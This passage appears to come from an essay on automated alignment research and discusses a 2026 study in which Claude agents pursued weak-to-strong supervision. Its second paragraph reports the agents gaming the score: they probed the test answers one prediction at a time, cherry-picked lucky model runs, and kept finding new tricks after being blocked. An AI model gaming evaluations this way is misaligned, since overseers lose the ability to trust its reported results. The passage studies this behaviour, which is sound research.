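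In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to AI agents at Anthropic. The teacher and student were Qwen models with half a billion and four billion parameters, respectively. In the main test, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a total of 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

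The agents had some advantages over the researchers. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were adapting published ones. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some agents trained many versions of a model and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out the correct answers to individual questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

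The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on other data to check whether they worked more generally. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, but the other failed on programming. They also adapted one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out enough of Sonnet's existing knowledge.

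The study also offers some support for Pfau's worry about shared errors. Agents given no separate starting directions soon converged on a few kinds of idea. Giving each agent a different direction kept their ideas more varied and led to better results. This is an easy way to make copies of one model work more independently, although it doesn't remove the assumptions they learned in training.

Leike (2026) explained on X that Anthropic chose the problem of learning from weak supervision because most alignment research isn't clear-cut. Progress on it could let agents work on problems where people can give only unreliable feedback. But the agents improved so quickly because a computer scored every attempt against the correct answers. A developer using the agents' methods on a real safety assessment would have no such score, and would have to trust that methods that correct a small model's mistakes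 also correct an expert's.

A larger model can more plausibly avoid learning a poor teacher's mistakes when it already has the relevant knowledge. Training data drawn from much of the internet contains plenty of evidence about which replies people prefer. It may contain much less about how to tell whether a system more capable than the model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ended as another source of known answers. An agent would receive a project's notes, code and early results, and would have to continue the work or predict its outcome. It would be scored against the project's later results, even where the researchers had expected something different.
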